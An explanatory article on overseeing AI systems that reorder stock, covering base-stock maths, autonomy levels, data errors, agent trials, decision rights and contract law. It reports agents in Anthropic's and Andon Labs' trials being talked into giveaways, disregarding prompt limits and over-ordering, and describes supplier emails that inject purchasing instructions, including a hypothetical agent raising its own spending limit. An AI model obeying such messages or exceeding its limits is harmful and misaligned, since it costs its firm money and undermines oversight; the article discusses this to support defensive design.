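# Oversight of AI systems that reorder stock: approval thresholds, audit trails, rollback and the extension of autonomy

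## What is closed-loop replenishment, and how much of it runs without people?

Replenishment means deciding when and how much stock to order or move so that a shop or warehouse can meet demand. In closed-loop replenishment, software forecasts demand, calculates an order, sends it to a supplier or another warehouse without waiting for a person, and feeds the resulting deliveries and sales into its next calculation. This is attractive because a large retailer may reorder many thousands of items a day, more than its planners can check one by one. It also needs oversight, because a mistaken order can commit money before anyone has seen it. How much authority the software should have depends partly on how it arrives at an order.

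### The loop

The cycle begins with the stock record, a database entry for one item at one site. It holds the number of units on the shelf, due from suppliers and owed to customers. A forecast then estimates demand over the coming days from past sales and, in better systems, from prices, seasons and planned promotions. The software uses the forecast to set a target for the total stock on the shelf and on its way. It orders the difference between the target and what the firm already has. The goods arrive after a delay called the lead time. Customers buy the goods, tills and warehouse scanners update the record, and the calculation starts again.

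Replenishment is closed-loop when the system sends the orders it calculates without human intervention and uses the resulting sales to forecast demand for the next ones. Those sales only partly reflect what customers wanted, because they also depend on the stock that earlier orders put on the shelf and on that week's prices. If a product sells nothing because it is out of stock, a forecast that treats the zero as a lack of interest will be too low.

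### How much to order

The standard way to set the target is the base-stock rule. At each opportunity to order, the software brings stock up to a fixed level S:

S = d × (L + R) + z × σ × √(L + R)

Here d is mean daily demand and σ is the standard deviation of daily demand, which measures how far demand on single days strays from the mean. L is the lead time and R is the review period, the time between opportunities to order. The firm sets the multiplier z according to how cautious it wants to be.

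Take an item with the following illustrative numbers. Customers buy 100 units a day on average, with a standard deviation of 30. The lead time is 8 days, the firm orders daily, z is 2, and a unit costs $10. An order that goes out today arrives in 8 days, and tomorrow's order arrives in 9, so the stock that the firm has or has ordered by tonight must last for 9 days. Mean demand over that time is 900 units. The uncertainty grows more slowly than the mean, because good and bad days partly cancel. If the days are independent, their variances add: nine days with a variance of 900 each give 8,100, whose square root is 90. Twice 90 is 180, so

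S = 900 + 180 = 1,080 units.

The 180 units are the safety stock, which the firm holds in case demand exceeds the forecast. If z is 2 and demand is normally distributed, nine-day demand stays below S about 98% of the time.

The software compares S with the inventory position, which is stock on hand plus stock on order, minus orders owed to customers. On an ordinary morning the item might have 280 units on the shelf, 700 on order and none owed, for an inventory position of 980. The order is then 1,080 − 980 = 100 units, the same number customers bought the day before. If the software left out the stock on order, it would compare S with the 280 units on the shelf and order 800 instead of 100, then order about as many again the next day.

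Now suppose that a promotion doubles sales for a while, and that nobody has told the forecasting model about it. The model treats the extra sales as normal demand and raises its forecast from 100 to 200 units a day. The promotion ends and customers go back to buying 100. The inventory position is 980, as on any other morning, but the target has moved:

S = 9 × 200 + 180 = 1,980 units.

The order is therefore for 1,000 units instead of 100, and the firm has spent $9,000 on 900 units too many. It loses that money if the goods spoil before they can be sold; otherwise the money is only tied up in stock.

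The formula worked as designed, but its input was wrong. It also magnified the error, because it multiplies the daily forecast by nine days to set the target. A forecast just 10 units a day too high adds 90 units to the order, nearly doubling it. The mistake is also hard to see afterwards. While the forecast stays at 200, the following days' orders return to about 100 units each, since the rule again replaces only what customers bought. Stock on the shelf looks normal until the delivery arrives eight days later. If someone corrects the forecast the next morning, the target falls back to 1,080 while the inventory position stands at 1,880, and the software orders nothing for nine days while customers buy up the surplus.

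### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

Three kinds of software can run this loop, and they fail in different ways. With a fixed rule, a person sets the numbers in the formula and the software applies them, so the same stock record always produces the same order, and anyone can check it with a calculator. A rule with demand fixed at 100 would never have ordered 1,000 units after the promotion, but it would also have missed a lasting doubling of demand until somebody changed the setting. Simple rules can still over-order after a promotion. If the rule sets d to the average of the last seven days' sales, a week-long promotion misleads it as much as it misleads the most complex model.

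Statistical and learned models estimate such numbers from data. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, contrasted machine learning with the "traditional statistical engines" of older forecasting software, and predicted that 70% of large organisations would adopt AI-based forecasting by 2030. It described "touchless" forecasting, which doesn't need frequent manual input, as a goal. Supply chain executives told McDaniel (2026), an adviser at Gartner, that AI had already been part of their processes for at least a decade, and he cites automated forecasting by machine learning as a common use. A firm can learn the forecast and keep the base-stock formula, or it can train a model that goes straight from data to an order quantity. The choice affects oversight. In the example, a planner who sees a forecast of 200 for an item that sells 100 knows at once that the forecast is wrong, but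 a model that outputs only "1,000 units" gives the planner no forecast to check.

An agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as an ordering system or email. Gartner (May 2025) gave the example of a procurement agent that buys supplies based on stock levels, projected demand and market conditions. It distinguished such agents from robotic process automation, the older software that repeats scripted steps. The language model does not have to do the calculations itself. *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (Supply Chain Management Review, 2026) presents a design in which the operations researchers Saravanan Venkatachalam and Arunachalam Narayanan use the language model as a control layer that interprets what a planner wants, passes settings to separate forecasting and optimisation models, runs them and explains the results.

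One example of the design involves an unnamed maker of packaged consumer goods. Five days into a month, a monitoring agent detected sales in one region more than 5% above plan, along with signs of a competitor's stockout and an unplanned regional promotion. It called a forecasting agent, which raised the region's three-week forecast, and then a simulation, which projected a stockout within 14 days and a fall in service from 96% to just over 80%. An optimisation agent compared the remedies and, because expedited production was slow and expensive, recommended moving 1,000 units from a central warehouse with excess stock. Planners kept the final decision. Because the manufacturer is unnamed and the service levels are projections, the example shows how the parts fit together but gives little evidence of how often they work.

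The unplanned promotion in that case is the same sort of event that caused the $9,000 error above. An agent that can read a promotion calendar or a colleague's email has information that a forecast fitted to sales data lacks, and might have prevented the error. It might also misinterpret the email, a kind of mistake that a base-stock formula cannot make. An agent may call a learned forecast that feeds a fixed formula, so a single order can pass through all three kinds of software. Evidence that one layer is reliable does not show that the others are.

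### Four levels of authority

How capable the software is and how much it may do alone are separate questions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which designers build an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and argue that it is a design decision. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action, while a modest one can have a great deal if its task is narrow and simple. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which grows with the tools an agent has. An ordering agent that can only reorder one item from one supplier has little agency, even if it runs all year without supervision.

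Scales of autonomy are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, developed the idea into a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They distinguished four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In replenishment, these correspond to the stock record, the forecast, the order quantity and the sending of the order. A firm can fully automate the first three and still leave the last to a person. They cautioned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so a planner who stops calculating orders and starts checking them has a new job,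 with its own difficulties.

The four middle levels of the ten-level scale come closest to what an ordering system needs. At these levels, the computer suggests an action, carries it out if a human approves, carries it out unless a human vetoes it in time, or carries it out and then informs the human. Here is what happens to the mistaken order of 1,000 units at each level.

| Level of authority | What the software does with the order | If nobody looks that day |
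|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Displays it to a planner, who places an order separately | No order goes out |
| Act after approval | Prepares it and holds it until a planner approves | No order goes out |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces it and sends it at a set hour unless a planner stops it | The order goes out |
| Act and report | Sends it at once and lists it in a report | The order goes out |

The right-hand column matters most because on many days nobody will review the orders. Under approval, if a busy planner doesn't respond, the order for 1,000 units does not go out, but neither does the correct order for 100 units on any other day. One missed order lowers the item's expected stock just before a later delivery from 180 units to 80, and two missed days in a row leave the shelf empty even if demand is only average. Under a veto arrangement, both orders go out if the planner doesn't respond.

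Feng and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy for AI agents, named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and tasks with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts this scale and attaches stricter controls to the higher levels.

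The scale from Feng and colleagues fits stock orders imperfectly, since their running example is an agent that researches and writes a report on the economy. Recommending an order falls somewhere among their first three levels. A system that sends small orders on its own and holds large ones for a planner corresponds to their approver level, which they consider suited to work with many low-stakes decisions. But the scale does not include a veto on a single action. Their observer can only shut down the whole agent, so a planner at that level could stop the order for 1,000 units only by halting replenishment of every other item, and would have good reason to hesitate.

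A firm therefore does better to set the system's authority by type of order than to set one level for all orders. The same software might place and report orders of about 100 units, wait for approval on an order of about 1,000, and only recommend an order when the item is new and has no sales history.

### How far autonomy has got by late 2026

The few reports of actual use point to a low level of autonomy. McDaniel drew on dozens of conversations with supply chain executives at two Gartner conferences in spring 2026, and summarized their answers about how much of their work was autonomous as "very little". Some companies let the output of their demand-planning software trigger further action without a person, but most do not. He distinguishes this from automation more broadly, whose extent he calls unclear but well above that of four years earlier. The executives were not a representative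 sample, but people who travel to hear about autonomous supply chains are unlikely to lag behind the rest of their industry.

Survey figures on adoption use looser definitions. The consultancy Capgemini surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 13 countries and found that 22% of organisations had piloted or implemented AI agents in their supply chains, up from 16% in 2025, according to *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations*, an article in the logistics trade magazine MH&L. Gartner (2026) put the share of enterprises using agentic features in their supply chain software at only 5% in 2025. The two figures for 2025 need not conflict, since Capgemini's includes pilots and Gartner's covers features of one type of software. Neither figure separates agents that place orders from those that answer questions about them.

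Most firms are also adding AI to the processes they already have. When Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior supply chain leaders in November 2025, 17% were pursuing an immediate redesign of their processes and workflows, while 83% were applying AI to particular uses or scaling it gradually. MH&L's *AI Not Reducing Purchasing Cost for Supply Chain* reports that only 18% of organisations in a Gartner survey of procurement chiefs had fully defined when AI may operate autonomously and when a person must approve, the lowest figure among the seven preparations the survey covered. Companies have been quicker to spend on automation than to set such rules. *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 83% of organisations in a Gartner survey of 243 senior leaders, at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, had spent at least $3 million on automating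 supply chain planning.

Some forecasts are bolder. In March Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2031 companies would resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention. In the same release, it advised restricting full automation to low-risk decisions for now, because the technology is immature and data is poor. It also forecast that 60% of enterprises using supply chain software would adopt agentic software by 2030. In a survey of 469 chief executives and other business leaders, Gartner (2026) found that eight in ten expected "autonomous business" to be the dominant form of business by 2030. Such expectations can fall. MH&L reports that in the Capgemini survey, the share of respondents foreseeing fully automated supply chains within three to five years dropped from 37% in 2025 to 25%.

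Gartner's most recent forecast, reported by Gibson, is that only 5% of organisations that automate some of their supply chain planning will make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously by 2030. This is far more modest than the March prediction and difficult to reconcile with it. The two forecasts count different things, and a firm might let software reroute late deliveries while people still set the plan. But if 95% of these organisations still involve people in more than 90% of their planning decisions in 2030, software can resolve most disruptions a year later only if disruption response hardly counts as planning, or if a few highly automated firms handle most of the disruptions. The published announcements do not explain how Gartner arrived at either figure, but the lower one agrees better with what executives describe.

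Vendors' claims call for extra caution. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, write that a loop of detecting, deciding, acting and learning that once took days can now close in minutes. Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, which sells business software. They also concede that most supply chains still depend on people to interpret outputs and act across disconnected systems. In May, Gartner (2026) warned of "agent washing", or relabelling conventional automation as agentic. By its account, autonomous planning requires software to generate plans, select the best one and execute it without human intervention, and most current products fall short of that. Most of their agentic features interpret queries, make recommendations or hold conversations. Gartner judges that vendors who promise end-to-end autonomy before 2027 are overstating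 what is possible. Gartner sells advice to buyers of such software, so it is not disinterested either, but its warning agrees with the executives' own accounts.

Replenishment is nevertheless one of the likelier places for autonomy to spread. Gibson reports that Gartner's analysts see more potential for automation in routine operational decisions, such as replenishment, than in designing a warehouse network or setting inventory policy. Gartner recommends automated changes to replenishment parameters as an early use, reasoning that errors there cost little. That holds for small changes. In the example, raising z from 2 to 2.5 adds 45 units, or $450 of stock, to the target S. But S is also a replenishment parameter, and the unnoticed promotion did $9,000 of damage by raising it from 1,080 to 1,980 overnight.

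## What goes wrong when the loop runs unchecked?

The forgotten promotion raised the target through the forecast, but errors can enter the loop in other places. The stock record may be wrong before the calculation starts. During a shortage, sales may understate what customers wanted, which lowers the next week's order. An agent may buy badly even with good data, or follow buying instructions in a stranger's email. Failures tend to last longer when they produce no order at all than when they produce a strange one, which someone may notice.

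### Stock that exists only in the system

Suppose a delivery of 100 units arrives for the item in the example, and a worker types in 1,000 (the numbers are again illustrative). The recorded inventory position jumps from 980 to 1,880, while the real one stays at 980. The software orders nothing for nine days, as it would with a real surplus, while customers buy 900 units. On the tenth morning the recorded position has fallen to 980 and the software orders 100 units, but only 80 are actually left. They sell that day, and the shelf is then empty for a week until the new order arrives.

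Ordering has resumed, but the shop does not recover. The software keeps the recorded position topped up to 1,080, of which 900 units don't exist, so only 180 real units are ever on the shelf or on their way. When a customer buys one of them, its replacement takes about nine days to arrive and sell. The shop therefore sells an average of 20 units a day to people who would buy 100. If the forecasting model takes those sales for demand, it lowers d to 20, and with the same safety stock the target becomes

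S = 9 × 20 + 180 = 360 units.

Nobody can buy the missing units, so the recorded position can never drop below 900 and the software stops ordering. Retailers call such units phantom inventory. Nothing in the loop corrects the error, so it lasts until a person counts the shelf.

A much smaller error can stop the software from reordering a slow-selling item. If a shop aims to keep three units in stock and a thief takes all three, the record still shows three, so the software orders none. A record that is too low makes the software order too much, but staff can see the surplus.

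Inventory records are often wrong. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 shops of one retailer and found that 65% were inaccurate. A system that reordered stock from those records without checking them would have started from a wrong number about two times in three. The figure includes records that were off by a single unit, so it doesn't mean that 65% of orders were badly wrong. The data are also some years old and come from one company, and other firms may do better.

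The best-known case of bad replenishment data is Target Canada. Target, an American discount chain, opened its first Canadian shops in March 2013 and announced its withdrawal from the country in January 2015. Castaldo (2016) reconstructed the episode from interviews with former employees in *The Last Days of Target*, published in the magazine Canadian Business. Junior staff had hurriedly entered the details of tens of thousands of products into a new system, typing inches where it expected centimetres and mixing up width and length. By one estimate Castaldo reports, about 30% of the information in the system was correct, compared with 98% or 99% in Target's American operation. Goods filled the distribution centres while shop shelves stood empty. Overoptimistic sales forecasts also contributed to the collapse, so bad data was not the only cause.

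In Castaldo's account, managers judged replenishment analysts by the share of their products that were in stock. Some analysts found that if they switched off automatic replenishment for a product, the system no longer reported it as out of stock. Their figures improved even though the product had stopped arriving, so anyone who relied on the in-stock report would have concluded that availability was improving.

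### How lost sales lower the forecast

A till records what customers bought, which can be less than what they wanted. When a shop sells out, its sales show only that demand was at least as high as the stock. Statisticians call such data censored. A forecast that ignores this can reduce orders week after week, even when the stock record is accurate.

Suppose the item from the example keeps for only one day, like fresh bread. On half the days customers want 70 units and on the other half 130, which gives the same mean of 100 and standard deviation of 30 as before. If the shop orders 100 a day, it sells 70 on the quiet days and all 100 on the busy ones, an average of 85. A system that forecasts from average sales then orders 85. The shop now sells 70 or 85, an average of 77.5, so the system orders that. The next average is about 74, and the order keeps shrinking toward 70, the demand on a quiet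 day.

By then the shop turns away 60 customers every busy day, or 30% of total demand, yet its forecast looks perfect. The system predicts sales of 70, the shop sells 70, and nothing goes to waste. If the system also estimates σ from sales, it finds no variation and calculates that the item needs no safety stock. A planner reviewing forecast accuracy would probably rank this item among the best, so the shortage can continue as long as the firm measures its performance against sales.

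The spiral is slower for goods that keep, because safety stock makes empty shelves rare. The usual remedy is to mark the days when an item sold out and treat sales on those days as a minimum estimate of demand. But this depends on detecting empty shelves, which phantom inventory hides. With 900 nonexistent units on record, a week without sales looks like a week without demand. Feedback can also push orders too high, and small swings in a shop's sales can grow into large ones at its suppliers.

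### Agents that buy badly

The failures described so far can happen without a language model. Agents built on language models can also make poor decisions when the data is adequate. Most of the public evidence for this comes from a few demonstrations in which an AI developer or a testing company let an agent run a small business.

The best documented case is Anthropic's *Project Vend*. For about a month in 2025, the company let one of its models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, started with some money and instructions to make a profit. It chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the company's messaging system. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves and secretly posed as the wholesaler.

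Claudius was fairly good at monitoring stock and reordering items that were running low, but it did badly when a purchase called for commercial judgement. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense and expensive metal, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Buying a large batch to sell at a loss caused the sharpest fall in the shop's net worth. Claudius also gave discount codes to nearly anyone who argued for them, announced that it would abolish them, and was offering them again within days. Its prompt said that the machine held about 10 units of a product per slot and the storeroom about 30, and that orders should not be "excessively larger than this", but a model can disregard instructions in its prompt.

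Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and shops in three cities. Claudius could now always see what each item had cost and could compare suppliers in a web browser. It still had no means of paying, so a person checked every purchase. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the published chart shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady weekly profits from October. Some purchases were still poor, and the shop sold its own branded hats at a 50% loss.

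Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedure. Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product, so it quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. A second agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. This result is discouraging for plans to have one model approve another's orders, though it comes from a single shop.

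Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, while its staff gradually tired of haggling. A laser engraver that Andon Labs bought also accounted for some of the profit on tungsten cubes. The trial therefore can't show how much any one change contributed. The case for forced research rests more on plausibility, since an agent that has just looked up a cost is less likely to sell below it.

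Andon Labs then tried larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that the founders signed a lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave the agent a debit card. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) says that the only parameters were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written by Luna, claims that most decisions, including inventory orders, happen without human input. Luna's account of its own independence is weak evidence, but it fits what the founders told reporters.

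Luna, an AI store manager, kept buying candles. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale as merchandise, The Star reports. Putting them on sale was the more instructive mistake, because the agent had apparently lost track of why it had bought them. The shop had lost $13,000 by the time of the report. Memory was still a problem in August, when Luna dismissed an employee for lateness after forgetting the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

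The company's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026. Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and hired the baristas, opened accounts with wholesalers and ordered the supplies. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* puts the café's budget at a little over $21,000, of which less than $5,000 remained in May, though much of the spending was on one-time setup costs. Mona bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café. On some days it ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

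An Andon Labs employee told reporters that the likely cause was the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. As old orders dropped out of the window, the agent lost its record of them. If that is right, the agent bought again because it left out stock already on order, which is the mistake that the inventory position exists to prevent. Requiring the agent to check a database of open orders before buying would deal with that part of the problem.

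Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of an AI agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. The agent also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. When it noticed a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. The time suppliers spend sorting out cancelled orders doesn't appear in the café's accounts. Willison, a software developer, objects that such experiments take time from people who never agreed to take part, and argues that a person should approve any outgoing action that affects others.

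These trials show that capable models, given money and the freedom to spend it, make purchasing errors that a competent shopkeeper would not, but they can't show how often. None had a control group, such as a similar café with a human manager, and new cafés with human managers lose money too. The organisers also have their own interests. Anthropic sells the model it was testing. Andon Labs builds its reputation on finding out where agents fail, and Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon's founders were using the shop to stress-test the agent and improve benchmarks rather than to maximise retail margins. Reporters are also more likely to write about an order for 6,000 napkins than a correct order for milk. The agents had a much wider job than reordering stock, and no formula set their order quantities. A firm that lets an agent adjust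 the inputs to a base-stock rule should expect fewer absurd quantities, because the formula still calculates the order, but the trials give little indication of how many fewer.

### Messages that steer purchases

Someone can also deliberately make an agent that reads email or chat fail. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as text in the same context window, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. It may accept a false claim in the message as fact, or follow an instruction in it, which is known as prompt injection. This causes harm when the model can act on what it has read, for instance by placing an order.

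In the worked example, a supplier might email that the minimum order is now 1,000 units and that the price goes up tomorrow. A base-stock formula can't read the email and orders 100 units as usual. A learned forecast can't read it either, although fake sales could skew it. An agent might check the claim against the contract, or it might order 1,000 units that afternoon. Even a true but one-sided sales pitch could have the same effect on an agent inclined to please.

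Anthropic's staff found several ways to exploit the agents. One employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for his preferred name for the new chief executive, and Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the actual post. Another proposed a contract to fix the price of a large quantity of onions for January. Both agents were ready to sign until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems stem from training models to be helpful, which makes them treat customers more as a friend would than as a merchant would. Claudius refused requests for harmful goods in the first phase, so the weakness lay more in commercial judgement than in a general readiness to obey.

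Anthropic then gave the agent to reporters at the Wall Street Journal to see how it fared with people outside the company. The newsroom's agent had authority to order inventory and set prices, and was supposed to make a profit, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco, shop run by artificial intelligence* reports that the journalists talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5. They eventually got the entire inventory for free, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The participants were trying to break the agent and had nothing to lose, so the trial is weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would try, but it shows that determined people can succeed through ordinary conversation, without technical skill.

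The reporters also published what they had done, whereas a dishonest supplier would keep quiet and would do better to make small requests. If its emails persuaded an agent to order 110 units a day instead of 100, or to accept a price 3% too high, each order would look normal, and the loss could continue until someone compared the orders with the forecast or the prices with the contract.

### Orders that never appear

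Excess stock, such as a delivery of 6,000 napkins, is easier to notice than missing stock. The café's baristas put Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf in view of the customers and called it the "Hall of Shame". When a reporter visited in June for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), she asked for a cinnamon bun and learned that the agent hadn't ordered any, and that most of the menu was unavailable. By then Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the agent was checking supplies down to the box. The screen on the wall showed 18,486 kronor left from 300,000, a larger starting sum than earlier press reports gave.

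The shortage seems to have become deliberate. In Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese report from November, a barista says that Mona stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer because too much of it went unsold. Only a packaged chocolate ball remained, and people who came in for lunch left. The report is second-hand, but the June visit makes it believable. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that the fees for running the model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. Waste had presumably fallen, because the café had almost no food left to throw away. But its sales data could no longer show what fresh food would have earned, which is an extreme case of censored demand.

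An approval queue cannot catch an order that the software never proposes. A planner who reviews every order above 500 units will catch the order for 1,000 after the promotion, and may catch the napkins, but will never see the order that phantom inventory suppressed, even if the threshold is lowered to a single unit. In the accounts, an order that is too large shows up as an invoice and, in the example, $9,000 of surplus stock. A missing order shows up only as money saved, because the firm has no record of the sales it lost.

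To find missing orders, someone has to start from a list of what the firm ought to be selling and look for items with no sales. The item in the example normally sells 100 units a day, so one day without a sale is reason enough to check the shelf. Problems with slower items take longer to detect. If an item sells one unit a day on average and customers arrive independently, the chance of no sales on a given day is about 37%, so one blank day means little, but the chance of seven in a row is less than one in a thousand. For an item that sells once a fortnight, it takes 98 blank days to provide the same evidence of a problem. The normal rate has to come from sales before the trouble began, or from other shops, because the item's own forecast will have fallen along with its sales.

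## Who may decide what, and who answers for a bad order?

Looking for missing orders has to be somebody's job, or it won't happen on a busy day. Entering promotions into the forecasting model also has to be somebody's job, and in the example nobody did it. Decision rights specify in writing who or what may propose, approve, carry out, stop and answer for a decision. They work best when a firm assigns each of these powers over replenishment separately, because software may handle one well and another badly.

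### Eight powers and their owners

The table below assumes a firm in which a planner looks after a group of items day to day, a supply manager (in retail, often a category manager) manages stock and supplier relations, and finance controls budgets and payments. It is a starting point for a firm to adapt to its own roles.

| Power | What the system may do alone | Who decides the rest | Who answers for it |
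|---|---|---|---|
| Change a forecast | Update it from sales data | Planner, who also enters promotions | Planner |
| Change a target or safety stock | Recalculate S within set bounds | Supply manager, who sets z and the bounds | Supply manager |
| Place an order | Send it if it is within the limits | Planner, or the supply manager if the planner changed the forecast | Supply manager |
| Change supplier | Recommend one | Supply manager, from a list that finance has checked | Supply manager |
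| Expedite an order | Recommend it and show the extra cost | Planner, within a freight budget | Supply manager |
| Cancel an order | Recommend it | Planner | Supply manager |
| Alter a limit | Nothing | Finance, at the supply manager's request | Head of finance |
| Stop the system | Stop itself after an error | Any planner may stop it, but only the supply manager may restart it | Supply manager |

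Each row has one owner because two people sharing responsibility can each assume that the other is checking. The supply manager therefore answers for the order of 1,000 units, although a wrong forecast caused it. The manager can then ask the planner about the forecast, and the planner can ask marketing why it never mentioned the promotion. Marketing needs a written duty to announce promotions, because a planner can't enter one that nobody has announced.

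If a firm requires a manager's signature to change safety stock but lets the system change the forecast without approval, it controls the less dangerous of the two numbers, as the forgotten promotion showed. The table therefore sets bounds on S itself, which depends on both.

Cancelling an order can leave a shelf empty. If the system cancelled all 700 units on order for the item, the 280 on the shelf would last less than three days. A replacement order takes eight days to arrive, so the shelf would be empty for about five. Stopping the system can do the same kind of damage. At Target Canada, analysts switched off replenishment for some products because it improved their in-stock figures. When the system is stopped for an item, a fallback policy (a simple, tested ordering rule) should therefore take over, and someone whose pay doesn't depend on those figures should receive a list of stopped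 items.

Arun Kumar of Altimetrik, a technology company, would put responsibility higher up. In SupplyChainBrain's *How Supply Chains Can Responsibly Implement Agentic AI at Scale*, he warns that AI decisions often fall between technology teams and business units, and argues that the head of supply chain is responsible for every outcome, whether a person or a model made the decision. He concedes that the head of supply chain can't review every use of AI, and would reserve that person's direct attention for the costliest failures. His view is compatible with the table if the head of supply chain answers for choosing the owners listed there and for giving them a manageable job.

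### Why software needs segregated duties

Segregation of duties is the accounting principle that no single person should control every step of a transaction. An employee who can add a supplier to the books, approve an order and confirm that the goods arrived can invent a company and pay it. If three people each hold one of those powers, none of them can commit this fraud alone.

Separating duties protects against mistakes and manipulation as well as embezzlement, so it is useful even though software has no reason to embezzle. Suppose an agent may add suppliers, raise its own order limit and approve orders. A stranger emails to offer an item at $8 instead of $10 if the firm buys 5,000 units today. The agent adds the stranger as a supplier, raises its limit to allow the order and approves a purchase of $40,000. The log shows three steps, but all of them depend on one model's reading of one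 email. If three independent reviewers each missed such a fraud one time in ten, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. A model that has already believed the email may approve every step, so its three checks could be little more likely to catch the fraud than a single check.

Having a second model approve orders helps less if both models share the same weaknesses, as Anthropic's shopkeeper and chief executive agents did. A check is more valuable when it uses different evidence. Finance can look up a new supplier in a company register and phone a number that didn't come from the email. Accounts departments also commonly compare the purchase order, the delivery note and the invoice before they pay. This catches an invoice for goods that never arrived. It would not catch the order after the promotion, because all three documents would show 1,000 units, so someone still has to check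 whether the firm needed them.

The principle also applies to the people who work with the software. A data scientist who can retrain the forecasting model should not also be able to widen the limits on its output, and a planner who doubles a forecast should not approve the resulting order.

### Separate identities for agents

Accounts and permissions enforce the separation on a computer system. An agent needs its own account. If it uses a planner's login, the log can't show which of them placed an order, and the firm can't lock out the agent without also locking out the planner.

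The agent's account should follow the principle of least privilege and carry only the permissions its task requires. To reorder the item in the example, the agent must read the stock record and create orders for listed items, from listed suppliers, at contract prices. It does not need to add suppliers, change their bank details, edit limits or delete log entries. The ordering system itself must refuse such actions, because the agent may attempt them even if its prompt forbids them.

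A firm can also separate the agent that reads email from the one that spends money. If a supplier claims by email that the minimum order is now 1,000 units, the first agent can pass on only that figure. Any instruction hidden in the email then reaches only an agent that cannot buy anything. A false figure still gets through unless conventional software compares it with the contract.

People can also exploit an agent's permissions. If a planner may approve orders of up to $5,000 and an agent may place orders of up to $10,000, the planner could get around the lower limit by asking the agent to place the $10,000 order for 1,000 units. The ordering system should apply the lower of the two limits whenever an agent acts on someone's request.

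Separate accounts for AI agents create administrative work. When an employee leaves, the personnel department normally closes that person's accounts, but no similar event prompts anyone to close an agent's account. Each agent account therefore needs a named owner and an expiry date.

### When the order becomes a contract

Once an order reaches a supplier, who answers for it is partly a legal question, and the answer depends on the jurisdiction. In the United States, the starting point is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted. The West Virginia Legislature's version of Section 14, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did. It also allows an electronic agent to form a contract with a person. The term "electronic agent" covers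 any automated ordering program, whether it uses a fixed rule or a language model.

Under section 9 of the model Act, an order that a firm's computer sends automatically on the basis of stock data counts as the firm's own act. The buyer in the example therefore can't get out of the purchase of 1,000 units on the ground that nobody looked at it. Section 10 lets an individual undo some slips made while dealing with a company's machine, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, if the machine offered no chance to correct them. It doesn't let a company undo its own machine's errors in the same way. The general American law of mistake still applies, but it rarely helps a buyer who has simply predicted demand badly.

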